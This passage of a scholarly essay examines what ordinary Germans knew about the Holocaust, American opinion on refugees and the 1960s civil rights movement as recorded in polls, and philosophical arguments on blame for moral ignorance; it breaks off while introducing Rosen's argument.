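People knew much less about the gas chambers than about the shootings. The extermination camps were in occupied Poland, away from large towns, and few soldiers on leave had seen them. The historian Peter Fritzsche concludes from wartime diaries that Germans knew more about the massacres of 1941 and 1942 than they learned about the camps at any point in the war. Many postwar claims of ignorance relied on this difference. Fulbrook observes that people who said they had known nothing about "it" often meant only the gas chambers, leaving out the shootings, the deportations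 and the years of discrimination that they had watched or taken part in.

Some of the remaining ignorance was deliberate. *The Germans and the Holocaust* (Bankier, 1990) finds that large sections of the population knew or suspected what was happening, and that most people seem to have consciously avoided finding out more. Philosophers call it affected ignorance when someone chooses not to find out something morally important. Some people also found the news hard to believe. By November 1944 the Nazis and their collaborators had murdered more than five million Jews, but in a poll that month fewer than a quarter of the Americans who answered believed that the Germans had killed over a million people in concentration camps.

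Germans who discussed the killings often treated them as a crime. In Minden in December 1941, the SD heard people say that Jews and "Aryans" were all created by God and that such brutality was incomprehensible. When the last transport of Jews left Lemgo in the summer of 1942, even some Nazi Party members in the crowd thought the deportation too harsh. Later in the war, many people saw the Allied bombing as punishment for what Germany had done to the Jews. A rumour in Bavaria held that enemy aircraft had spared Würzburg because nobody had burned down its synagogue. People who thought that God was punishing them, or who told each other in Stuttgart in 1944 that "Jews are human beings too", had recognised a wrong. Fear of Jewish revenge is weaker evidence of this, because people could feel it without a bad conscience and Nazi propaganda encouraged it.

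Others took advantage of the deportations. In Berlin, some people were glad to move into the homes of deported Jews or get their belongings, and some denounced Jews who had gone into hiding. In Hamburg, the retired teacher Luise Solmitz watched children cheer as they searched the rubbish bins outside a home from which the police had taken elderly Jews.

### Bishop Galen's protest

One public protest seems to have forced the regime to retreat, at least partly. In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients they considered incurable. The programme, known as T4, went much further than the compulsory sterilisation that Germany had introduced in 1933. By August 1941 its staff had gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people.

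Officials tried to keep T4 secret but failed. In July 1941, according to Aish's *What the Germans Knew*, Kellner wrote that the mental hospitals had become "murder centers". On 13 August, the Bishop of Limburg wrote to the justice minister to complain about the killings at Hadamar. He said that local schoolchildren recognised the buses that brought the victims and called them murder boxes (*Schreiben des Bischofs von Limburg an den Reichsjustizminister*, 1941, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images).

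In a sermon on 3 August 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic Bishop of Münster, told his congregation that officials were drawing up lists of "unproductive" patients to kill (von Galen, 1941, *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*). He quoted the articles of the criminal code that made murder a capital crime and required anyone who knew of a planned killing to report it. He had therefore reported the plan to the public prosecutor and the police, but had received no answer. Spartacus Educational's *August von Galen* quotes his warning that if unproductive people could be killed, then "woe to all of us when we become aged and infirm!" He added that badly wounded soldiers could be killed too.

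One propaganda official wanted to hang Galen. Goebbels replied that only Hitler could decide that, and that if anything happened to the bishop, the people of Münster and perhaps all of Westphalia would stop supporting the war. No one arrested Galen, and later in August Hitler suspended the gassings. Galen's sermons and wider public anger were probably important reasons, although some historians note that T4 had already reached its original target. Hospital staff went on killing patients in smaller numbers at many more places until the end of the war. Some of the men who had run T4's gas chambers moved on to the extermination camps in Poland.

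Galen did not speak out for the Jews. Evans writes that at least one Jew asked him for help, and that he did nothing, even in private. That September he wrote a letter endorsing the war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". His argument about disabled patients had depended on their belonging to his parishioners' families and on the fact that anyone listening might one day become old or infirm, whereas few listeners could imagine becoming Jewish.

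A few other churchmen tried to protest on behalf of the Jews. In 1943 Konrad von Preysing, the Bishop of Berlin, asked his fellow Catholic bishops to sign a petition against the brutality of the deportations, and they refused. The Protestant bishop Theophil Wurm wrote to Hitler in July 1943 that the annihilation of "Non-Aryans" violated God's commandment. The regime soon banned Wurm from speaking or publishing but did not kill him.

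It is hard to say whether a sermon like Galen's would have saved Jewish lives. Murdering the Jews mattered far more to Hitler than killing hospital patients did, and Pope Pius XII feared that open protest would make things worse. In early 1943, however, a crowd of mostly non-Jewish women gathered in a Berlin street to demand the release of their Jewish husbands. The police released most of the men, though historians disagree about whether they had ever planned to deport them. The bishops made no public protest for other Jews, so we don't know what one might have achieved.

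### American opinion in November 1938

Americans could read about the pogrom in a free press and answer pollsters without fearing the Gestapo. Two weeks after it, Gallup asked whether they approved of the Nazi treatment of Jews in Germany. In the best-known version of the results, 94% disapproved. In the same survey, 71% opposed letting more Jewish exiles come to live in the United States, and 21% were in favour. Facing History & Ourselves' *American Public Opinion Data* (2021) includes people with no opinion on the first question, and gives 88% disapproving and 69% opposed to more exiles. The samples were unrepresentative in the ways that Berinsky and colleagues describe, but the gap between disapproval of the persecution and support for admitting more exiles is too large for sampling to explain.

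Many Americans also held antisemitic views. In April 1938, according to *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust*, 54% thought the persecution of Jews in Europe was partly the Jews' own fault, and 11% thought it was entirely so. In a 1939 survey, only 39% agreed that Jews should be treated in all ways like other Americans, and about 10% wanted to deport them. So American opinion in some ways resembled what Bajohr found in Germany, combining prejudice with a rejection of brutality.

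Besides prejudice, Americans had economic and political reasons for keeping refugees out. Unemployment was close to 20% in 1938, and most Americans wanted to stay out of Europe's troubles. In a January 1939 Gallup poll, 61% opposed admitting refugee children from Germany, most of them Jewish. Jewish Virtual Library's *What Americans Thought of Jewish Refugees Prior to World War II* reports that support for admitting them was slightly lower when the question did not mention that the children were Jewish. In a *Fortune* survey, 83% opposed letting in more European refugees than the quotas allowed, according to JTA's *Poll Reveals Majority Here Would Bar Doors to Refugees*.

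In 1938 Americans could not have known that the people they were turning away would face extermination, because the Nazis had not yet decided on it. American opinion later shifted. In Mosaic's *Have Gallup and the Holocaust Museum Cherrypicked Data to Defend FDR?* (2018), the historian Rafael Medoff cites a 1944 Gallup poll in which about 70% supported giving victims of Nazi persecution temporary refuge in the United States. By then people knew more about the killings, and temporary shelter was a smaller commitment than permanent immigration.

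### Indifference, complicity and fear

The American polls make it harder to blame all of the Germans' inaction on terror, since Americans who had no reason to be afraid also condemned the persecution and then declined to help. But condemning a foreign government is easy, and Americans might have been less critical of persecution by their own.

Historians disagree about how far indifference explains the German response. Ian Kershaw wrote that the road to Auschwitz "was built by hate, but paved with indifference". The Washington Examiner's *One Historian's Quest* reports that Otto Dov Kulka preferred to call the response passive complicity, and that he cited popular approval of the yellow star that Jews had to wear from September 1941. History News Network's *The Road to Auschwitz Wasn't Paved With Indifference* argues that genocide depends more on people who actively help than on bystanders.

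Evans puts more weight on fear. The regime executed around 15,000 people during the war, half of them German civilians, and could impose the death penalty for a joke about its leaders. He also disputes Kulka's evidence about the yellow star. Jews reported that strangers apologised to them or offered them seats on the tram, and foreign diplomats noticed similar sympathy. One man asked Klemperer why he was still alive, but others shook his hand and hurried on. From late October 1941 anyone who was friendly to a Jew in public risked arrest, and the Jew risked a concentration camp, so such gestures soon became rarer.

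We cannot tell from silence alone which of these explanations is right, because frightened people and indifferent people both keep quiet. What people did when they had a choice is better evidence. Nobody had to drop a Jewish friend in the summer of 1933 or bid for a deported family's furniture in 1942. Fulbrook (2022), in *Complicity and the Holocaust in Eastern Europe*, describes how conformity turned into compliance and then into complicity, as people who had joined in for safety or a career became part of the system of persecution. She thinks that during the war most Germans were absorbed in their own families' troubles and paid only brief attention to reports of atrocities.

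Germans most often failed to see the wrong in legal discrimination. Many, including some who later risked their lives against Hitler, did not think it unjust to deprive Jews of citizenship. A great many did recognise that the violence of 1938 and the wartime murders were wrong, but they lacked either concern or courage. Someone who knew where the trains were taking Jews and still took over one of their empty flats did not care enough about the people who had lived there. Himmler complained to SS leaders that every German had one "decent Jew" whom he wanted to spare, which suggests that concern rarely extended beyond personal acquaintances.

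Some of those who did care had the courage to help. About 3,400 Jews were still living in Munich when the deportations began in 1941, and about 100 of them survived in hiding. Each of these survivors needed several non-Jewish helpers, though some helped for money.

Many people clearly saw that the persecution was wrong only once it had become very dangerous to oppose. McKinney notes that, with hindsight, dissent would have been most effective in the early years of the regime. It was also less dangerous then, but at that stage the persecution consisted largely of boycotts, dismissals and snubs, which most Germans either approved of or did not think worth objecting to.

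## The United States, 1954 to 1968: what polls recorded about civil rights

Between 1954 and 1968 pollsters regularly asked Americans what they thought of racial segregation and of the people trying to end it. These polls are more direct evidence of public opinion than the police reports and diaries that historians of Nazi Germany have to use, and they recorded people's views before anyone knew how the argument would end. Most Americans supported the main civil rights laws, but most also thought that the demonstrators who demanded those laws were doing more harm than good.

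Segregation laws kept Black and white Southerners apart in schools, in restaurants and on buses, and local officials stopped many Black citizens from voting. In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's buses the following year, and in 1960 students started sitting down at whites-only lunch counters. Martin Luther King Jr., the movement's best-known leader, led campaigns in Birmingham in 1963 and Selma in 1965. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment and public places, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act a year later.

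The polls were better than those of the 1930s, because pollsters had moved towards random sampling after wrongly predicting the 1948 presidential election. But a national sample of 1,500 people usually included only about 160 Black Americans, so the overall figures mostly describe white opinion.

### White opinion before the marches

White Americans had been turning against segregation since the Second World War. *Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes* (Schwartz, 1967) collected questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly since 1942, when 30% of white Americans thought that Black and white children should go to the same schools. Just under half thought so in 1956, and more than 60% in the 1960s, a linear trend of about 1.6 percentage points a year. The share of white Americans who thought Black people should have an equal chance at any job rose from under half in 1944 to over 80% in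 1963. In nine Gallup polls between 1954 and 1961, 54% to 63% of Americans approved of the *Brown* decision.

These averages combine very different views in the North and South. In December 1963, 94% of college-educated white Northerners thought that Black people should have the right to use the same parks, restaurants and hotels as whites, compared with 26% of white Southerners who had not gone beyond grade school.

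White support was also weaker when polls asked about people's own children's schools and their own neighbourhoods. Schwartz found that at most about two-fifths of white parents would accept a mostly Black school for their children, and that the share fell between 1954 and 1963. In three polls between 1958 and 1965, no more than 31% said they would stay if Black people moved into their neighbourhood in great numbers.

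Few Americans thought civil rights was an urgent issue. From 1958 until the spring of 1963, no more than about 10% named race as the country's most important problem. A white Northerner in 1960 could sincerely oppose segregation but rarely think about it.

### The polls on the movement and its aims

The table compares some of the best-known polls on the protests with polls on what the protesters wanted. Most of the figures come from Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*, an archive that preserves the wording of each question. The rest come from Kohut (2015), Gallup, and Pew Research Center's *How public attitudes toward Martin Luther King Jr. have changed* (2023).

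| Date | Question | Respondents | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 1961 | Do you approve of what the Freedom Riders are doing? | The 67% of adults who could give some account of who they were | 22% approve, 61% disapprove | Roper Center |
| August 1963 | What are your feelings about the civil rights rally planned for Washington? | The 71% of adults who had heard of it | 23% favourable, 60% unfavourable | Roper Center |
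| May 1964 | Are mass demonstrations more likely to help or hurt the cause of racial equality? | All adults | 16% help, 74% hurt | Roper Center |
| October 1964 | Do you approve of the Civil Rights Act? | All adults | 58% approve, 31% disapprove | Kohut |
| March 1965 | Do you favour a law to guarantee an equal opportunity to register and vote? | All adults | 76% favour, 16% oppose | Gallup |
| May 1965 | Have you sided more with the civil rights groups at Selma or with the State of Alabama? | All adults | 48% civil rights groups, 21% Alabama | Roper Center |
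| August 1966 | How do you rate King on a scale from +5 to −5? | All adults | 33% favourable, 63% unfavourable | Pew Research Center |

The Freedom Riders were Black and white activists who rode buses together through the South to test court rulings against segregated travel. Mobs beat them, and one mob set fire to a bus. Gallup asked for opinions of the riders only from people who could say something about who they were, and 61% of that group disapproved. People often misquote this figure as a share of all Americans. Among all adults, about 41% disapproved and 15% approved.

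The 60% unfavourable figure for the March on Washington, where King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech, also covers only people who had heard of the march. About 43% of all adults had an unfavourable view of it. The 60% is made up of 35% who were unfavourable in general, 7% who expected violence and 18% who thought the march would accomplish nothing. Some of the last group may have wanted it to succeed. Even so, opponents clearly outnumbered supporters in both polls.

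Respondents to the question about mass demonstrations had to make a prediction, and someone who wanted racial equality could predict that demonstrations would hurt the cause. In October 1964 Gallup asked something closer to a moral question, whether Black Americans should stop demonstrating now that they had made their point, even though some of their demands had not been met. Lyons reports in *The Darkest Hours of Racial Unrest* that 73% said they should.

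### Supporting the law and opposing the marchers

Many supporters of the Civil Rights Act must also have wanted the demonstrations to stop. In October 1964, 58% of adults approved of the Act and 73% wanted an end to the demonstrations. These figures add up to 131%, so at least 31% of adults, more than half of the Act's supporters, must have held both views, give or take a few points of sampling error.

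King had described such people in April 1963 in *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. Police had arrested him for marching without a permit, and eight white Alabama clergymen had called the demonstrations unwise and untimely. King replied that he had almost concluded that the greatest obstacle to Black freedom was the white moderate, "who is more devoted to 'order' than to justice", rather than the Ku Klux Klan. He said such moderates agreed with the movement's goal but not its methods, and thought they could set the timetable for someone else's freedom. He wrote that he had heard "Wait" for years, and it had almost always meant "Never".

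King also answered the charge that the protesters caused tension. He said they were exposing tension that already existed, so that people would have to deal with it. Black leaders in Birmingham had tried negotiating first. Merchants had promised to take down the segregation signs in their shops, but most of the signs stayed up.

Many poll responses fit the kind of moderate King described. Soon after the Civil Rights Act passed, according to Kohut, 68% of Americans wanted moderation in enforcing it and 19% wanted vigorous enforcement. In May 1965, 45% thought President Johnson's administration was pushing integration too fast, and 14% thought it was not moving fast enough. That month, far more people sided with the marchers at Selma than with the state of Alabama, whose troopers had clubbed and tear-gassed them. Many Americans evidently objected to police violence against peaceful marchers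 but did not want rapid change to what the marchers were protesting against.

A preference for order is only part of the explanation, because many white Americans were also wrong about how Black people were treated. Kristof's *A history of white delusion* cites a 1962 Gallup poll in which 85% of whites said that Black children had as good a chance as white children of getting a good education. In 1963, more than 60% of whites thought that Black people in their own community received the same treatment as whites, according to The Nation's *White Noise in the ‘Conversation’ About Race*. Someone who believed this would see a protest as a demand for special treatment. In January 1967, 83% of Americans agreed that Black people would be better off taking the opportunities they already had than spending so much time protesting.

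Many people were also wrong about the protests. Washington Monthly reports that in the 1964 American National Election Study, a large academic survey, 58% said most of the movement's actions had been violent. There had been riots in several Northern cities that summer, but most civil rights protests were peaceful. In October 1965, 48% believed communists were involved in the demonstrations "a lot".

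These were factual errors, but not all of them were innocent. A white resident of Mississippi could tell without a government report that the Black school was worse. Many Northerners lived in segregated suburbs and had never seen a Black school, so their ignorance is easier to understand. But official information did not persuade everyone. In 1968 a presidential commission on the riots, chaired by Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois, warned that the country was becoming two societies, "one black and one white". Lyons reports that 52% of Americans disagreed and 36% agreed.

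Most white Americans could also support the law without having to change much themselves. In January 1964, 71% of Northerners but only 20% of Southerners wanted Congress to guarantee everyone service in hotels, restaurants and theatres. Such a law would transform the South but make little difference to most Northern restaurants. In 1966 King took his campaign to Chicago and marched through white neighbourhoods for the right of Black families to live there. A rock hit him during one march, and that month his ratings were the worst Gallup ever recorded for him. Northern self-interest probably contributed, but many whites also blamed the movement for earlier major riots, including six days of violence in the Watts district of Los Angeles in August 1965.

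### What Black Americans said

Most Black Americans supported King throughout these years. In May 1963, 92% of them had a favourable opinion of him, compared with 35% of white Americans, according to Pew Research Center. The national figure was 41%, because Black people made up only about a tenth of the sample. In a Louis Harris poll in February 1965, 94% of Black adults rated King's work for Black people's rights positively. CNN (2022) reports that in 1966, when 63% of all Americans viewed King unfavourably, 84% of Black adults viewed him favourably and 4% unfavourably. In polling on Selma, 95% of Black respondents sided with the marchers.

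Few Black Americans thought the movement was going too fast. In April 1963, 8% said King was moving too fast, 71% said his speed was right and 21% said he was too slow. In the same survey, 72% said they would join a peaceful march in their own area. Only about 170 Black people answered these questions, but the margins are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Overwhelming majorities of Black Americans in the 1960s recognised that segregation was wrong, and most whites told pollsters that they rejected segregated schools and buses. The claim that people at the time could not tell that segregation was wrong therefore leaves out Black Americans and is inaccurate even for whites. Many whites did, however, fail to recognise how much discrimination remained and how unreasonable it was to ask its victims to be patient.

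Black Americans also disagreed among themselves about tactics, so not everyone who criticised a protest failed to see the injustice. In January 1965, 64% of them thought that keeping children out of school to protest against segregation was a bad idea, and 19% thought it was a good idea. But they had much more confidence in demonstrations than whites did. In a Harris poll of October 1966, 85% of whites said that demonstrations hurt the cause, while in a 1969 survey 74% of Black Americans said that marches and picketing were helping it.

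White Americans could have found out what their Black neighbours thought, because newspapers printed Harris's and Gallup's results. King's 94% approval among Black Americans was strong evidence of what segregation was like for the people who lived under it, though it did not prove him right about everything. It should have made the 85% of white Americans who believed schooling was equal wonder whether they were mistaken.

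### Imagining oneself in the same position

In August 1966 Harris asked white Americans whether they would think it justified to march and protest if they were in Black people's position. According to the Roper Center, 46% said yes and 54% said no.

The question applies the Golden Rule, which the Germantown Quakers had used against slavery in 1688. It seems to have drawn more sympathy for protest than other questions did. Two months later, only 15% of whites told Harris that demonstrations were helping Black Americans, so many of those who thought protest justified must also have thought it unwise. But the two polls asked about different things. Harris also did not put the same question to a comparison group without asking them to imagine themselves in another person's position, so we can't tell whether imagining this changed anyone's answer.

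The 54% also show how a factual error can make the exercise fail. Someone who believed that Black children had good schools and Black workers had fair chances would imagine being in their place and find little to protest about. To use the Golden Rule well, white respondents needed to know what Black people's lives were like, and many of them did not.

### How whites misjudged other whites

Some white Americans who no longer supported segregation thought that most other whites still did, an error known as pluralistic ignorance. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found this pattern in a 1968 national survey. Fewer than a fifth of white respondents favoured strict segregation, but nearly half believed that most whites did.

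Whites who favoured segregation tended to overestimate how many others agreed with them, while those who opposed it tended to underestimate how many agreed with them. This would have made segregationists overconfident and their opponents more timid. A restaurant owner who did not mind serving Black customers might have refused to serve them because he expected to lose his white ones.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a much earlier survey of white fraternity members by Daniel Katz. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out because they believed that most other members did object. In 1976 the sociologists James Fields and Howard Schuman argued that the same mistake led whites to go along with segregation after they had stopped supporting it.

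One likely cause is that extreme members of a group attract the most attention. In the early 1960s, a white Southerner who followed the news would often have heard from George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, but seldom from a shopkeeper who privately doubted segregation. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that the media can still mislead people in this way by reporting acts of discrimination much more often than the widespread support for diversity. According to PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion*, about 82% of participants in their study agreed with pro-diversity statements, but participants guessed that only about 55% of Americans would.

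O'Gorman's respondents could choose desegregation, strict segregation or "something in between", and many chose the middle option, so the data do not show that most whites secretly wanted full integration. Some of those who chose the middle option probably accepted a good deal of discrimination. A respondent who thought that most of his neighbours opposed real integration might have been right, even if few of them would have called themselves strict segregationists. Pluralistic ignorance helps to explain why segregation outlasted its support, but it cannot explain why whites told pollsters in confidence that they disliked King, and much of the opposition to the movement was sincere.

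### Omar Wasow on protest, opinion and votes

The nearly three-quarters of Americans who thought that demonstrations hurt the cause might have been right. In a 2020 study, the political scientist Omar Wasow tested this with data on protests led by Black Americans from 1960 to 1972. He expected peaceful protests to win support by getting newspapers to write about rights, and violent protests to lose support by getting them to write about riots.

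Wasow first compared the timing of protests, nearly 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, speeches in Congress and poll responses. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after the Birmingham campaign, 48% did. Headlines and speeches about civil rights tended to increase shortly after peaceful protest increased, and peaceful protest also helped to predict public concern. Presidential campaigns, which many political scientists had thought more important, did not seem to raise public concern.

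He then examined 3,213 newspaper articles about 500 randomly chosen protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles on peaceful protests as in those on violent ones, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles on violent ones. Reporters wrote mainly about rights when protesters were peaceful, even if police attacked them, and mainly about disorder when protesters used violence, even if police had held back.

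To measure how protests affected votes, Wasow followed the same counties through the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed to protest if a protest with at least ten participants or ten arrests had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. He looked especially at counties that were at least 90% white, so that the results would mostly reflect white voters. He used the Democratic share of the vote because the party had become identified with civil rights by 1964. Exposure to peaceful protest raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points, and exposure to violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

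Places near riots in this comparison may have been turning against the Democrats for other reasons, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots. After a white gunman murdered King on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and rainfall doesn't depend on politics. If rainy places had fewer riots that week and then voted more Democratic in November, the difference could be due to the riots. Using this method, Wasow estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. He also checked rainfall before the assassination and later in April, when there were few riots, and found no clear relation to the vote.

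The Republican Richard Nixon narrowly won the 1968 election on a promise of law and order, against Hubert Humphrey, who had helped write the Civil Rights Act. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, assuming that the riots had lost Humphrey about two points in the affected counties. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations.

The weather method assumes that rain affects the vote only through riots. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies that use weather in this way and found 194 other routes by which it could influence the outcomes being studied. Wasow's checks on other weeks make some of these less likely but cannot rule them all out. His ordinary estimates for the riots are between 1.6 and 1.8 points, while his rainfall estimates for the same riots are at least three times as large. Such a gap can be a sign that rain affected the vote through some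 other route, so the smaller estimates are probably a better guide.

Another critic, writing in Current Affairs (2020), argued that the questions researchers choose and how they frame them influence what people see. A study of how riots hurt the Democrats, for example, can make white voters' reaction look inevitable, although those voters were responsible for it. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, since racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. He and two colleagues had found that riots in Los Angeles increased some voters' support for education spending.

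It is also uncertain how long any benefit from peaceful protest lasted. Another researcher reported that whites in counties with civil rights protests were still more liberal on race decades later than whites elsewhere. When critics controlled for how many students and graduates lived in each county in 1960, the effect fell by about half and mostly lost statistical significance.

Wasow's results suggest that the public was wrong to think peaceful demonstrations hurt the civil rights cause, but right about riots. Polls on the proposed law to open public places to everyone also suggest that peaceful protest did not hurt the cause. Support for the law rose from 49% to 61% between June 1963 and January 1964, a period that included the March on Washington. The murder of President Kennedy, who had proposed the law, may have contributed. But if the demonstrations reduced support in those months,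 something else more than offset the loss. Many white Americans seem to have moved towards the protesters' position while telling pollsters that the protests were counterproductive.

### How later generations judged the movement

King did not become popular immediately after his death. Zócalo Public Square's *Why Martin Luther King Had a 75 Percent Disapproval Rating* cites a Harris poll from early 1968 in which nearly three-quarters of Americans disapproved of him. His opposition to the Vietnam War and his demands for economic justice had reduced his support. CNN reports that after the assassination, 31% of Americans said he had brought it on himself.

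By the mid-1970s, 67% of Americans believed that the marches Martin Luther King had led had helped to speed up civil rights legislation. In early 1983 they were still split over making his birthday a national holiday, with 47% in favour and 48% against, but Congress approved the holiday that year. Gallup's *Martin Luther King Jr* records that King came second to Mother Teresa in a 1999 ranking of the people Americans most admired from the twentieth century. In 2011 Gallup repeated its rating question for the first time since 1966, and 94% of Americans, and 93% of white Americans, had a favourable opinion of him. In 2023, 81% told Pew Research Center that he had had a positive influence on the country, and 3% said his influence had been negative.

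Much of this change came from people changing their minds. CNN compared Americans aged 65 and over in 2011 with the same generation in 1966, and found that the share who viewed King favourably had risen from 41% to 89%. Deaths alone could explain this only if his admirers had been nearly twelve times as likely as everyone else to survive to 2011.

Older Americans who came to rate King more favourably did not necessarily change their minds about the protests. In 1966 they were rating a man who was leading marches through white neighbourhoods in Chicago, but by 2011 he was a national hero whom many people knew mainly from a few lines of one speech. Some older Americans may have come to see that they had been wrong about the protests, while others may have forgotten what they had disliked. Praising King had also become easy, and it required no view about any current protest.

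Opinion on interracial marriage changed even more, and fonder memories of one man cannot explain that change. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between white and Black people in 1958, 20% in 1968 and 94% in 2021. The Supreme Court struck down the bans that remained in 16 states in 1967.

Most Americans already supported the principle of the Civil Rights Act when Congress passed it in 1964. But the Supreme Court acted against the wishes of a large majority when it struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967. Approval of interracial marriage did not overtake disapproval until 1991, a much slower change than the later one on same-sex marriage.

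## Philosophers on whether past people could have known better

Since the 1970s philosophers have debated whether people in very different positions could have known that they were doing wrong. A white American who believed in 1962 that Black children had equally good schools could have learned otherwise from a Black neighbour, while a slaveholder in ancient Sumer may never have heard anyone argue that slavery was wrong. Most of these philosophers wanted to know whom to blame, which is a separate question, because someone might deserve blame for a wrong he could not see, or deserve none for a wrong he could have discovered only with extraordinary effort.

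### Sympathy against principle

Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, asked what happens when people's feelings are better than their principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, helps his friend Jim escape slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says white, then despises himself for being too weak to do right.

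Bennett points out that Huck's reasons all favour betraying Jim, and that only his feeling for his friend holds him back. It never occurs to Huck that slavery might be wrong, so he concludes that he is no good at morality and gives it up.

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, acted on his principles instead. In a speech to SS generals, he praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together. Bennett thinks Himmler kept his human sympathies but overrode them, and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result. This may be too generous, because Himmler had good reason to present himself as a sensitive man doing a painful duty, and some of the evidence comes from his physician, Felix Kersten, whose memoirs are not very reliable.

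Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen went enthusiastically to fight in the First World War, but what he saw there stopped him believing that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett does not, however, think sympathy should always prevail. A soldier fighting Nazi Germany would also have seen ghastly things, and Bennett thinks he would have been right not to become a pacifist because of them.

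Nomy Arpaly, in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, reads Huckleberry Finn as gradually noticing that Jim is a person like himself, which is partly why he cannot betray him. On this reading, Huck responds to a moral reason without knowing that it is one. If real people can do this, they have some access to moral truths that everyone around them denies.

But Huck is a fictional character, and Twain published the novel about twenty years after American slavery ended. John Woolman's unease over the bill of sale is better evidence, since most of his neighbours accepted slavery. Sympathy, though, often misleads people about whose suffering matters most. Eugenicists felt sympathy for children not yet born, and the British public felt more sympathy for missionaries than for the slaves who died in the same uprisings.

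### Upbringing and affected ignorance

In 1982 Michael Slote argued that the ancient Greeks were unable to see what virtue required of them on slavery, and that their society was largely responsible for this. Susan Wolf made a similar argument in 1987 using a fictional character, JoJo. Mason (2015) recounts the example in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*. JoJo is the son of an evil dictator who raised him to admire and copy his cruelty, and he has never questioned it. Wolf thought JoJo was not responsible for his crimes, because his upbringing had left him unable to tell right from wrong. She suggested that something similar might be true of slaveholders in the 1850s and Nazis in the 1930s.

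Neither the slaveholders nor the Nazis were as isolated as JoJo. Slaveholders in the 1850s knew what abolitionists thought of them. Arpaly notes that most Nazi war criminals did not grow up as Nazis. They went to church and studied Kant at school, and they usually adopted Nazi beliefs as teenagers or adults, often during fierce political arguments.

Michele Moody-Adams went further in 1994 and denied that a culture can make its members unable to know that a practice is wrong. She argued that their ignorance is usually affected, meaning that they choose it. *Culture and Responsibility* (Benson 2001) quotes her as writing that the truth in such cases "would be easy to know but for that choice".

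Moody-Adams had several reasons for this view. People often wrongly assume that someone who did not know a practice was wrong could not have known. Those who benefit from a practice also have a strong motive not to examine it. And a culture continues only because individuals choose to carry it on, so she thought it made little sense to blame the culture instead of them. She suspected that we excuse our ancestors partly to think well of our own heritage, and to avoid admitting that ordinary, decent people can do horrible things.

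Some ignorance clearly fits her description. Mason imagines a chief executive who asks for profits and does not want to hear how his staff made them. *You Oughta Know* describes a shopper who loves her designer heels and avoids reading about the sweatshop that produced them, because she suspects she would no longer want to wear them. Many Germans did the same on a much graver matter when they avoided learning more about the murder of the Jews.

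But people can have a motive not to know something without choosing not to know it. Freedman argues in *Knowing Better* that many people whose interests keep them ignorant haven't chosen ignorance, but thinks they should still have known better if the facts were easy to find. That second point is the half of Moody-Adams's claim that matters more for the question of access. Moody-Adams's account also fits the early Quakers awkwardly, since they had heard the whole argument and put off answering it.

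### Aristotle as a test case

Benson replied that Moody-Adams's account does not fit Aristotle. As a privileged free man, Aristotle had good reasons not to examine whether slavery was justified, but he examined it anyway, considered the objections, and still concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson thinks Aristotle was at least as likely to have been unable to see the truth as to have clung to a convenient belief.

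Oppression can also hide the evidence that it is wrong. If owners deny slaves an education and give them little chance to show what they can do, an aristocrat who never works beside them may see few signs of their intelligence. Moody-Adams thought criticism would be fairly easy for anyone willing to begin. Benson thinks this underestimates how much people's social position determines what they see.

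Aristotle probably had more evidence than Benson allows. He lived in Athens when the city gave citizenship to Phormion, a former slave who ran one of its largest banks. Ancient writers also reported that Aristotle's friend Hermias, whose relative he married, had once been a slave. If that is true, Aristotle was related by marriage to someone who did not fit his theory that some people are slaves by nature. He could have answered that Hermias was never a slave by nature. Because he could explain away every exception in this way, the evidence could do little to change his mind.

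Benson's argument is more convincing about a man born into slavery in Greece. Such a man might hate his treatment and still think of slavery as a fact of life, like illness. Before he could ask whether it was just, he would have to see it as an arrangement that people had made and could change. Benson does not claim that slaves ever fully accepted their owners' values. He concludes only that some cultural influences excuse some people from responsibility for some of their actions.

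In *Duties concerning islands*, Mary Midgley (1983) describes a failure somewhere between inability and refusal. She observes that Greek writers sometimes criticised slavery intelligently, but mostly concluded that "this should be investigated some day". She writes that inertia is "as strong as gravitation" when it coincides with self-interest.

### Rosen's ancient slaveholder

Gideon Rosen made the most influential case for excusing people who did not know better. His paper *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) starts with someone who trespasses in a wood because he missed the signs. If the trespasser was reasonably careful, he is not to blame, even though he could have checked the property records beforehand. Rosen then asks why ignorance of a moral principle should be any different.

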